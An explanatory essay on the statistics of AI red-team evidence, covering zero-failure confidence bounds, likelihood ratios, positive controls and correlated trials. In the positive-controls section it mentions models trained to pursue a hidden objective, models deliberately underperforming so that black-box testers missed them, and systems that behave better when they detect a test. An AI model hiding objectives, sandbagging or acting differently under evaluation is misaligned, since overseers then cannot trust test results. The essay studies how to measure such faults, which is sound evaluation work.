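# Drawing safety conclusions from small, selectively disclosed red-team samples

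## What a red-team engagement is and what gets claimed from it

In red teaming, a group of people attacks a plan, an organisation or a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a real opponent does. Armies did this first, and computer security specialists adopted it from them. AI companies now use it to test chatbots, image generators and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in other software on a user's behalf). A red-team engagement is one bounded exercise of this kind. Companies cite engagements as evidence that a product is safe, or that someone else's is not. Often that evidence is a few tests that someone with a stake in the result chose to run and then chose to publish.

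### Origins

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) traces the practice of appointing someone to argue the other side to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates and to war games. The red in the name comes from the war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research body working for the US government, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

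*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, shows most clearly what the military wanted from red teaming. The board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described a red team as something an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions. It also listed the usual ways red teams fail. Some lose their independence to the bureaucracy, or spend their effort working out what the sponsor wants to hear. Others leak their findings to outsiders and lose the confidence of the people who have to act on them. The board judged one large exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, to be "more demonstration than experiment". Its organisers had billed it as an experiment in which the opposing force would have some freedom of play, but then orchestrated events so that free play was impossible.

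The item about leaks reflects a difference between military red teams and current AI practice. The sponsor of a military red team also read its findings, and had commissioned the work to learn about problems. When a company publishes an engagement, the readers are customers, investors and regulators, who did not commission the work and cannot see what else the team found.

Computer security took over the military arrangement largely unchanged. The US National Security Agency formed red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems. The official US definition, in the *red team* glossary entry of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still describes people authorised to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" so that the defenders can improve. Practitioners distinguish this from penetration testing, a narrower search for exploitable flaws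 in a given target. A red team also examines the staff and procedures around the machines.

Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. In 2022, as Singh and colleagues recount, Google DeepMind had a language model write test cases, OpenAI had experts probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack its models and let them decide what counted as harmful. In August 2023, members of the public at DEF CON, a hacker convention, tried to make models from eight developers misbehave.

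*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming is, what it should cover or how to tell whether it has succeeded. Official definitions also differed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called it "a structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often carried out with the system's developer. A year later, *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defined it as evaluation by a third party, which, read strictly, excludes most of what the companies had been calling red teaming. Feffer and colleagues thought the activity useful, since all six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they objected to offering such a loosely defined practice as an answer to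 every safety concern, which they said "verges on security theater". Their findings describe the field in 2023 and early 2024, but the loose definition matters for later claims too, because a reader cannot tell from "we red-teamed it" what anyone did.

### From test to claim

In an invented case, a developer sells an AI agent that reads e-mail and handles records for businesses. A security firm red-teams the product at 12 client sites, one engagement at each, and then publishes write-ups of three. In all three, the testers achieved none of the goals they had set themselves. The write-ups do not mention the other nine engagements. The developer's sales staff now tell prospective customers that independent testing has shown the agent to be secure.

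Someone chose the sites before testing began, and that choice determines what the result can be about. A site may be an organisation, a particular deployment of the product or a laboratory copy of it. Testing an AI model alone leaves out the software, permissions and people that surround it in use. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, object to this because attackers go for the weakest link, whether that is the AI or the software around it. They add that components which are safe individually can still make a vulnerable system, and that suitable controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. Testing only the model may therefore make the product look safer or less safe than it is. The 12 sites in the example are real deployments, but they belong to clients who agreed to host a test and may not resemble the customers who did not.

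Choosing sites is part of the planning, or pre-engagement, stage. In ordinary security work, the parties also use this stage to write rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may touch, for how long, and for what purpose. Sinha and colleagues recorded which stages of an engagement appeared in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage. The researchers may have planned their tests without describing the planning, but without a record of the original goals, readers cannot tell whether those goals changed during testing.

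Feffer and colleagues found three sorts of team in their six cases: hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at an event, and language models set to attack other language models. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while in two cases experts tested for six or seven months before release. People with little time tended to repeat the kinds of failure that were easiest to produce and leave harder kinds untried. If the firm in the example sent two junior staff for an afternoon, "the product held" means much less than it would after a month's work by specialists, even though the sentence in the write-up would be the same.

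A trial is one test whose outcome somebody counts. It may be a single prompt, a longer run or a whole engagement. In the 12-site example it is a whole engagement, so the firm has 12 trials and has published three. If the write-ups had counted prompts instead, the same work might have appeared as several thousand trials, which would sound much more impressive.

Scoring means judging whether an outcome counts as a success or a failure. If the testers wanted to get a confidential record out of the company, and the agent retrieved it but a separate filter blocked the message containing it, one scorer will say that the product resisted the attack and another that the agent failed. The scorer may be a person or a second AI model, and either can be wrong. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points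 out that this name is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of attack *goals* achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A tester who makes a hundred attempts at one goal and succeeds once may therefore report a success rate of 100%.

Someone also decides when to end the engagement, perhaps because the budget has run out, the testers have had their first success, or the client feels reassured. That reason is part of the result, so a write-up that omits it is incomplete.

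Feffer and colleagues found no standard for publishing the results of an engagement. The organisers shared specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had uncovered in only half of the six cases studied, and none gave the full cost of the exercise. They may have good reasons to withhold details, since a detailed account of a working attack helps the next attacker. Those reasons apply much less to the denominator, which is the number of trials run, including those not published. In the example, the denominator is 12, but a reader of the three write-ups cannot know that.

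The last step is drawing a conclusion, which is often stronger than the earlier steps support. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drawing on a workshop of testers and officials, observed that red teaming indicates how a model might fail, but people treat it as a guarantee (CSET, 2025). Someone who says "We will red-team this model for safety" is describing an attempt to measure something, but listeners hear a promise about the result.

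### Three kinds of claim

People may use a red-team result to claim that a particular failure happened (an existence claim), that failures happen at a certain rate (a rate claim), or that the system is safe or safer than another (a safety claim). Each claim needs different support, and writers switch between them within a paragraph.

The distinction follows one that Chouldechova and colleagues draw between descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims, which they explain with a medical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% of those on the standard one. The claim that the first figure is higher is an undisputed descriptive claim about the people in the study. The claim that the treatment would also raise survival among other patients is inferential. It uses the observed figures to estimate unobserved ones, so it needs an argument that the participants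 represent the wider population. The claim that the treatment is superior is evaluative. It requires the inference and also a judgement that three-year survival is the right measure, when side effects, cost and access might matter as well.

An existence claim about an AI system is descriptive. If testers at one site got the agent to send out a confidential record, and got the same result when they repeated the attempt, then the agent can do that in that configuration. The claim requires a correct reading of the outcome and a record of the version and settings tested. It doesn't require sampling theory, and it holds even if the testers picked the site, were unusually skilled or tried for weeks. Chouldechova and colleagues accordingly exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism of attack success rates.

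A clean result, in which the testers observed no failure, has no such direct use. It shows only that these testers did not succeed at these sites in the time they had. People usually go further and claim that the product is safe, which covers attackers who have not yet tried and sites nobody has tested. One counterexample would refute that claim, and three engagements without an observed failure leave nearly all of those cases unexamined. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for inferring safety in deployment from test results: there must be enough trials to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, the test inputs must represent what the system will meet in use, and passing must reflect some general property of the system rather than training to pass that test. Three published engagements are a small sample, the firm chose which to show,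 and the write-ups offer no evidence on the third condition.

Clean results at several sites are still real evidence of safety if an unsafe version of the agent would have failed at almost every site. Kaur shows that when failures are common, a clean record can count for more than a single observed failure. When failures are rare, a single observed failure counts for more. The next section calculates how many trials are needed for a clean record to be informative.

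An existence claim also supports only limited conclusions, and people who publish failures overclaim about as readily as those who publish successes. "We made the agent leak a record" does not establish that the agent leaks records often, or that a competitor's agent would have done better. All six of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied turned up problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. If nearly every system fails under enough pressure, a failure does little to distinguish one system from the rest, though it may be very useful to the engineers who have to repair it.

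Comparisons also require similar test conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a researcher who compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. No medical journal would accept this, yet they find the equivalent in published work on AI attacks, where one method gets a single try at each goal and another gets hundreds. Similarly, a claim that the agent is safer than its competitor is justified only if attackers had similar goals and made similar efforts against both products, and scorers made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate on both.

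### Who gains from which result

Published red-team results can be biased towards reassurance or towards alarm. When the developer has a product to sell, the bias is often towards reassurance. Feffer and colleagues noted that a team inside the company may never recommend blocking a release, because of its conflict of interest, while outside teams that might recommend it usually lack the power to make it happen. But a developer can also gain from an alarming result, because reporting that a new model carried out a difficult attack both warns readers and advertises how capable the model is.

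Security vendors have similarly mixed incentives. A firm that sells defences gains when its tests show that everyone else's systems are vulnerable. When the same firm is hired to assess a client's product, the client wants good news and may pay for another assessment next year. *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* (2025), from the analyst company Forrester, put the price at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for a full assessment. Forrester's pitch to security managers mentioned brand reputation and customers who "want safety reports", and advised them to use red teaming to prove their own value. Forrester was promoting its own paid report, so this is weak evidence of how buyers behave, but it shows which motives a seller expects them to have.

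In the 12-site example, the firm could have either interest. If the developer paid for the work, three clean write-ups please the customer. If the firm sells its own protective software for AI agents, it might have preferred to publish three break-ins, and the same 12 engagements might have included three. Neither interest makes a result false. Anyone with access to the same version can retry a reported failure, and if it recurs, it is real whatever the finder's motives. A clean result depends much more on trust in the tester, because an outsider who repeats the test and also finds nothing still does not know how hard the original team tried.

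## What a few test results can prove about a failure rate

Suppose the security firm in the 12-site example had drawn its sites at random from all the developer's customers, run each engagement independently and published every result. Three clean engagements would still be consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

### The highest rate that fits a clean record

Let p be the agent's failure rate, meaning the share of customer sites at which an engagement like these would break it. One engagement comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent engagements all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 90%, three clean results in a row would happen once in a thousand attempts, so a reader who sees three can dismiss that rate. If p were 30%, they would happen about a third of the time, and the reader cannot dismiss it. By convention, statisticians draw the line at one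 in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 63% for three clean engagements and 22% for 12. For 520 prompts with no harmful answers, it is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

The 95% upper bound means that if the true failure rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, though people often read it that way. The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. Even a flawless agent would have a bound of 63% after three engagements, because three trials cannot distinguish it from an agent that fails at half its sites.

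The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is very close to 3/n for larger samples. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Smith, Winkler and Fryback note in *The First Positive* (2000) that the rule agrees with the exact figure to the nearest percentage point above 30 trials. For three trials, the rule gives a useless bound of 100%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

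*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent is reported to have been used in 167 patients without a reaction. The upper bound on its reaction rate is 1.8%, which is 12 times the known rate for the old agent. The 167 patients without a reaction therefore do not rule out that the new agent is much worse than the old one.

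Many AI evaluations calculate error bars with a formula that breaks down on small samples. The error bars extend 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n) on either side of the observed rate, where n is the number of trials. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. If three engagements produce no failures, the observed rate and the square root are both zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of 0%, plus or minus 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials with known true rates. Even at 100 trials, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

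Bowyer and colleagues also consider the exact method too cautious. They recommend either an approximation called the Wilson interval or a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a stated belief about the failure rate and updates it on the results. If the starting belief is that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the Bayesian upper 95% limit is 53% after three clean engagements and 21% after 12, compared with 63% and 22% under the exact method. The choice of method should make little difference to a prospective customer's conclusions.

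### How far a clean result should move an opinion

A customer mostly wants to know whether this product is one of the unsafe ones, and a bound does not answer that. Kaur approaches the question by comparing two hypotheses: an unsafe system that fails at rate p, and an acceptable one that fails at a lower rate s. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − s)]^n

A reader multiplies their pre-test odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio closer to 0 is stronger evidence of safety. Kaur usually sets s at half of p, reasoning that safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. With 520 clean prompts, an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. A reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at 44%.

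Turning the formula round gives the number of clean trials that would bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − s)], or roughly −ln τ / (p − s)

The number grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, as Kaur's figures show:

| What a clean record would achieve | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
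| Give an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of a clean record | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Public sets of a few hundred prompts are thus large enough to provide some evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred prompts, but far too small for failures a thousand times rarer. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, even a clean record cannot halve the odds that a model is unsafe once the unsafe rate drops below about 1 in 72,000. Comparing two models takes more trials than judging one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 and one that fails half as often, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each.

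The table doesn't show how rare some of these clean records would be. If the acceptable system fails half as often as the unsafe one, it has a one in ten chance of getting through the 458 prompts in the first column without a failure, and a one in a hundred chance with 915 prompts. A company that ran the larger test and promised to release only if it found no failures would nearly always hold back an acceptable product. It would do better to calculate the ratio for the number of failures it finds. In the 458-prompt test, each failure roughly doubles the ratio, so it is about 0.2 after one failure and 0.4 after two, which is still evidence in the product's favour.

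The problem goes away when the hypotheses are further apart. If "acceptable" means a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and "unsafe" means 1 in 100, then 232 prompts without a failure cut the odds that the system is unsafe tenfold, and an acceptable system has a 98% chance of producing that result. Much therefore depends on which two rates are compared, a choice that has nothing to do with the test itself.

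The threshold τ depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the better bet when the odds that the system is unsafe have fallen to 1/L or lower. Since those odds are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the test has to deliver a ratio of at most

τ = 1 / (L × starting odds)

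A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01, the bottom row of the table. A regulator who weighs the harms the same way but already thought the system ten times more likely to be acceptable than unsafe needs only 0.1. Kaur prefers this derivation to a threshold chosen by hand, and it forces people to state their assumptions. But L and the starting odds are still matters of judgement. A developer bears the losses from delay while its customers bear most of the harm from breaches, so the two have reason to choose different values of L.

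By the same arithmetic, if s is half of p, one failure should count for more than a test with no failures when the unsafe rate is below about 0.69/n, which is 1 in 750 for a set of 520 prompts. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, a test with no failures lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by about a quarter, while one failure raises them by half. At 1 in 100,000, a test with no failures barely changes the odds, and one failure nearly doubles them.

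For more common failures, Kaur calls a test with no failures stronger evidence than a test with one, but at an unsafe rate of 1 in 100 both results are good news. An unsafe system would produce about five failures in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three, so a single failure fits the acceptable system better. It cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of about 7, compared with 14 for no failures. One failure in 520 prompts is evidence that the system is unsafe only when the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 375. An existence claim still needs only one reproduced failure.

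Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Anyone can check the formulas with a calculator. The failure rates that go into them are assumptions, as Kaur acknowledges, because developers have published few measured rates. A reader might still keep the affiliation in mind at the next step of the argument, which favours the kind of skilled testing that security companies sell.

### When one engagement is worth thousands of prompts

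The sample sizes in the table apply to a fixed list of prompts, most of which would get a harmless answer even from an unsafe system. A capable red team instead keeps searching until it finds a weakness or gives up. For such a team, Kaur replaces p and s with the rates at which the whole procedure succeeds against unsafe systems and against acceptable ones.

Suppose the team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean engagement then has a probability of 0.1 if the system is unsafe and 0.9 if it is acceptable, so it cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold. Kaur measures this in bits, where each bit halves the odds, and a ninefold cut is 3.17 bits. A tester using a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get the same reduction, if unsafe systems fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. Three clean engagements by this team cut the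 odds by a factor of 729, more than the hundredfold reduction in the table's bottom row.

The three write-ups in the 12-site example could therefore be strong evidence against an agent that the team would break at 90% of sites. This is consistent with the bound of 63%, since 90% is far above it. The same results are only weak evidence against a moderately bad agent. If "unsafe" means that the team would succeed at 30% of sites, and it still breaks 10% of acceptable systems, three clean engagements only about halve the odds that the agent is unsafe.

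Now suppose that the team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones. It looks just as strong, because its success rate against unsafe systems is unchanged. But a clean engagement is now only slightly less likely with an unsafe system (0.10) than with an acceptable one (0.15). It provides 0.58 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable, and five clean engagements together provide less than one from the team that discriminates between the two kinds of system. If both rates were 90%, a clean result would provide no evidence either way. A very strong team can easily have similarly high rates for both kinds, because determined attackers succeed against most current AI systems. Kaur invented all these percentages for illustration.

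The calculation requires measured rates. Measuring the rate for unsafe systems takes a positive control, which is a system that the organisers know has the fault and give to the same testers under the same conditions. In the 12-site example, the developer could plant a flaw in a copy of the agent and include it among the client sites without telling the firm which one it was. The testers' failure to find anything at three real sites would mean very little unless they usually found the planted flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never report how often their testers catch them.

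*AuditBench* (2026), a collection of language models with deliberately implanted faults, provides such controls. It builds on an earlier exercise in which four teams examined a model deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective. The teams did not know what they were looking for, and three found it. That is a 75% success rate, but with only four trials, the exact 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. If no team would report such an objective in a model without one, a clean report from a fifth team would cut the odds that a model had one by three quarters at the observed rate, but by less than a fifth at the bottom of the interval. Because the control is itself a small sample, every clean result that relies on it is subject to this uncertainty.

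The planted fault must also be as hard to find as a real one. *AuditBench* warns against using models that confess when asked, because testers catch them trivially and real concealment is nothing like that. A fault that is too easy to find makes the testers seem better than they are. So does a fault that appears equally in and out of tests, if the real system behaves better when it detects a test. In another exercise that *AuditBench* cites, testers who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

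The success rate against acceptable systems is even harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable. Kaur advises assuming the highest plausible rate, which is cautious because it understates the evidence from a clean result. But for a strong team, that rate may be so close to the success rate against unsafe systems that a clean result counts as little evidence of safety.

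### Failures too rare to find by testing

Engineers knew the limits of failure-free test records long before chatbots existed. Civil aviation required that some flight systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated at NASA how much testing it would take to demonstrate a similar standard, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. One failure is the minimum, because a test that stops there has a high chance of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one.

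Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that if a tester starts with no particular view of the failure rate and sees no failures for a period t₀, the probability of surviving a further period t is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A clean run therefore gives only an even chance of another clean run of the same length. The same reasoning applies to separate trials. If all failure rates are equally likely at the start, three clean engagements give an even chance that the next four will also be clean, which is much less than "secure" suggests to a customer with hundreds of users.

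Repairing faults as testing finds them has diminishing returns, because testing exposes the faults that show up often and leaves those that seldom do. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total test time at the 40th failure was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. At the 130th failure, it was 70 times the expected time to the next one. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule this out except another long run without a failure. A developer who patches a model after a red-team finding therefore cannot simply carry over the clean results from the earlier version.

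Language models have one advantage over aircraft, which is that testers can run many tests quickly. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can be tested quickly. A system that gets one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second. Testers can likewise run many copies of a model at once and put thousands of prompts to it in a day. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but said the remaining doubt was whether the test set-up and scoring could be trusted. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

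Newer sampling methods need far fewer trials than Kaur's table requires to find rare failures, because they don't draw their trials at random. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues give a model a random batch of prompts, keep those that produce the worst responses, generate variations on them and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated the probability of extremely long responses for 12 models, and of endlessly repetitive ones for ten of those models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) covers repeated answers to a single query. It samples from a less safe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, then corrects for the modification. With 500 samples, it can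 estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would most likely have found no harmful answers.

Kaur named more efficient searching of this sort as what could move the boundary, and for some failures it has. The staged method, however, needs a failure that comes in degrees, so that testers can tell which responses are getting closer. Excessive length comes in degrees, but an agent that sends out a confidential record may show no sign beforehand that it is close to doing so. The modified-model method alters the model's internal activity, which outside firms can seldom access. Eshra and colleagues stress that their probabilities hold for the artificial set of prompts they defined, not for what users will type.

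### What earlier evidence can add

If tests alone cannot support a claim about rare failures, the rest of the support has to come from prior knowledge. Winkler and colleagues use the contrast-agent example to show how much difference such knowledge can make. A doctor who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one might be 95% sure that its reaction rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor's upper 95% limit falls to 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. They think it is better to be open about such knowledge than to pretend to have none.

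Starting with no initial belief about the rate is also difficult, because statisticians' standard ways of expressing ignorance give different results after a clean record. After three clean engagements, one gives an upper limit of 53% and another 44%, and variants of these methods can give limits arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues think the usual choices are unrealistic in medicine because they put half the initial belief on rates above 50%. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that where failures must be extremely rare, two of the same choices can instead be dangerously optimistic after a clean record, because they add unjustified assumptions.

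A strong prior belief needs its own evidence. In a worked example by Littlewood and Strigini, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, an engineer would have had to put that chance at 46% before the test began. They examined possible sources of such confidence and found each weaker than engineers tended to suppose. For example, if a development method has produced three successes out of three, and nothing else is known about it, the next product has a four in five chance of succeeding. Even that assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure resemblance for software.

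Later work on software reliability uses conservative Bayesian inference to draw on earlier evidence without overstating it. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then accept the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

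Suppose that an assessor of the e-mail agent can justify a 50% chance that it has no flaw of the relevant kind, and has no other view about its failure rate. The worst case is that any flawed version fails at just over 20% of sites, because among failure rates above 20%, the lowest are the hardest to detect. The assessor can then be 66% confident after three clean engagements that the failure rate is no higher than 20%, and 94% confident after 12. If the assessor can justify only a 10% chance of no flaw at the start, 12 clean engagements support 62% confidence. Few people could justify a 50% chance that a large language model has no exploitable flaw. They might justify it for a simple control outside the model, such as one that gives the agent no access to confidential records.

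## What counts as one test, and how results differ between sites

An upper bound or a likelihood ratio depends on n, the number of independent trials, which the security firm could count in more than one way. Suppose its testers made 50 attempts at each of the 12 sites and none succeeded. Counting each site as one trial gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of sites that such a team could break. Counting each attempt as one trial gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the share of attempts that succeed, but this bound holds only if the 600 attempts were independent, which they almost certainly were not.

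### A hundred probes, one trial

Trials are independent when the result of one does not help predict the result of another. When one expert sends a hundred probes to one deployment of the e-mail agent, the results are far from independent. Every probe meets the same permissions, filters and model version. The expert thinks of all the probes and adjusts each one to the agent's response to the last. If a filter blocks the first ten attempts to send out a record, it will probably block the next ninety.

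Kaur therefore counts such a campaign as one trial. A second trial begins when another operator, or an automated attacker with a fresh random seed, runs the whole procedure again with no knowledge of the first run. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misapply the likelihood-ratio calculation in their own favour by counting probes instead. In Kaur's example of a team that can tell unsafe systems from acceptable ones, one clean engagement divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine. Anyone who counted the team's hundred probes as a hundred engagements would divide the odds by nine a hundred times, a factor of more than 10^95.

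The extra probes are still useful because the team is more likely to find a fault that the site has in a longer search, which makes the single trial more informative.

Failures can be just as repetitive. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that a network of government AI institutes ran together. In one part, two AI agents tried each of a set of hacking puzzles ten times, and both failed one puzzle every time. The researchers traced a failed download to the test machine, which could not look up a web address, although the file opened normally in a browser. The 20 recorded failures therefore probably share one cause in the test set-up, but the researchers thought more capable agents would probably have found a way round such faults.

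### Effective sample size

Results from one site, one tester or one family of similar prompts are usually somewhere between unrelated and identical. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1. If each site contributes m attempts, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With 4 sites, 50 attempts at each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 200 attempts are then worth about 18 independent ones. Other ways of dividing up the work give very different results at the same correlation:

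| Sites | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 19.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

If results from the same site have a correlation of 0.2, four sites can yield at most 4 / 0.2 = 20 effective trials, however many attempts the testers make. Spreading 200 attempts across 20 sites instead of four yields nearly four times as many effective trials.

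Sets of test prompts have the same weakness, because their writers often produce many variants of a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1 between results within a family, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. A set of 520 prompts would then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

The effective sample size is a rough guide to the precision of an average, and Kaur advises against putting it into the exact formula for an upper bound. The better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between sites and calculates directly how likely a clean record would be. If all 200 attempts at the four sites came out clean, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the average failure rate per attempt. The beta-binomial model would give about 7% if the correlation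 is 0.2 and 16% if it is 0.5. A record without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster, so the testers have to get their estimate of the correlation from elsewhere.

### Two denominators in one model card

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model from 2023, shows how one test can have two denominators. Kaur recounts that the company tested the model on 328 harmful prompts held out from training. For four of them, its response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

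But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses. The card does not give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The card also says that about half the responses were affected in one flagged case, so responses to the same prompt were correlated.

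The per-prompt figure measures how many of these prompts can produce a harmful response within five tries, while the per-response figure measures how often a single response is harmful. Kaur considers the per-response figure closer to a claim about deployment, since users receive responses. The per-prompt figure is more relevant for an attacker who can retry. A company can provide both by publishing the number of prompts, the number of responses to each, and the number of failures per prompt and per response.

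### When each site has its own failure rate

A random-effects model treats the tested sites as a sample from a larger population in which failure rates differ. Site i has its own underlying rate, θᵢ. These rates have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describes how much sites differ. Testers do not see θᵢ. They see the share of their attempts that succeeded, which differs from θᵢ by chance. With k sites and m attempts at each, the variance of the average result is

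(σ² + v / m) / k

where v is the average variance of a single attempt within a site. More attempts reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more sites reduce everything. The correlation used above comes from the same model: ρ is σ² divided by μ(1 − μ).

Suppose testers make 50 attempts at each of four sites and succeed 2, 5, 10 and 23 times. The success rates are 4%, 10%, 20% and 46%, and the average is 20%. Treating all 200 attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%, which is far too narrow.

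The four rates have a standard deviation of 18.5 percentage points. Chance error with 50 attempts per site accounts for only a small part of that, and removing it leaves an estimate of 17.8 points for σ. The standard error of the average is 18.5 / √4 = 9.3 points. With only four sites, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. The interval for the average site therefore runs from 0 to about 50%, after cutting off the impossible negative values.

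A customer deciding whether to install the agent wants to know the failure rate at the next site, which is their own. A prediction interval for that rate has to allow for both uncertainty about the average and variation between sites, so its half-width is 3.18 × √(17.8² + 9.3²), or 64 percentage points. The next site's failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 84%. Using log-odds, which cannot produce negative rates, changes the intervals to 2–58% for a typical site and 0.2–93% for the next one, but the practical conclusion is the same.

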